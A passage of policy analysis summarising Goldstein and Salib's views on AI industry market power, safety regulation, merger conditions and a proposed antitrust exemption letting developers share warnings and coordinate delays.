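Conditions also need enforcement after the deal. Some US states have let competing hospitals merge in return for promises about price and quality. In 2022, the FTC reviewed such mergers and found evidence that prices rose substantially in several cases and that quality sometimes declined. Quality would be even harder to track in AI, so a regulator would need specific conditions, such as access for a named evaluator, instead of a general promise to remain safe.

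Under utility-style regulation, the government usually lets one company dominate and controls its prices and quality. Goldstein and Salib think this would be disastrous for AI, because nobody can predict which technical approach will work, so several companies need to try different ones. US nuclear plants also became safer after deregulation, which suggests that price control isn't what makes a dangerous industry safe. A government could give inspectors the power to shut down an AI developer's models without controlling its prices.

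Goldstein and Salib prefer that governments not intervene against market power for now, because the prospect of profits encourages innovation and competitors that catch up keep those profits temporary. But they want governments to regulate safety. If governments left both market power and safety unregulated, they would be relying on customers to notice dangers that mostly threaten other people.

A narrow exemption would probably be the easiest of these changes to make, but its value depends on how often antitrust law stops developers from cooperating. Congress could find out by permanently exempting the sharing of warnings and exempting joint delays for two or three years. Companies would report each use to the Justice Department and the government's AI testers. If companies rarely used the exemption, antitrust concerns were probably not the main obstacle to cooperation.
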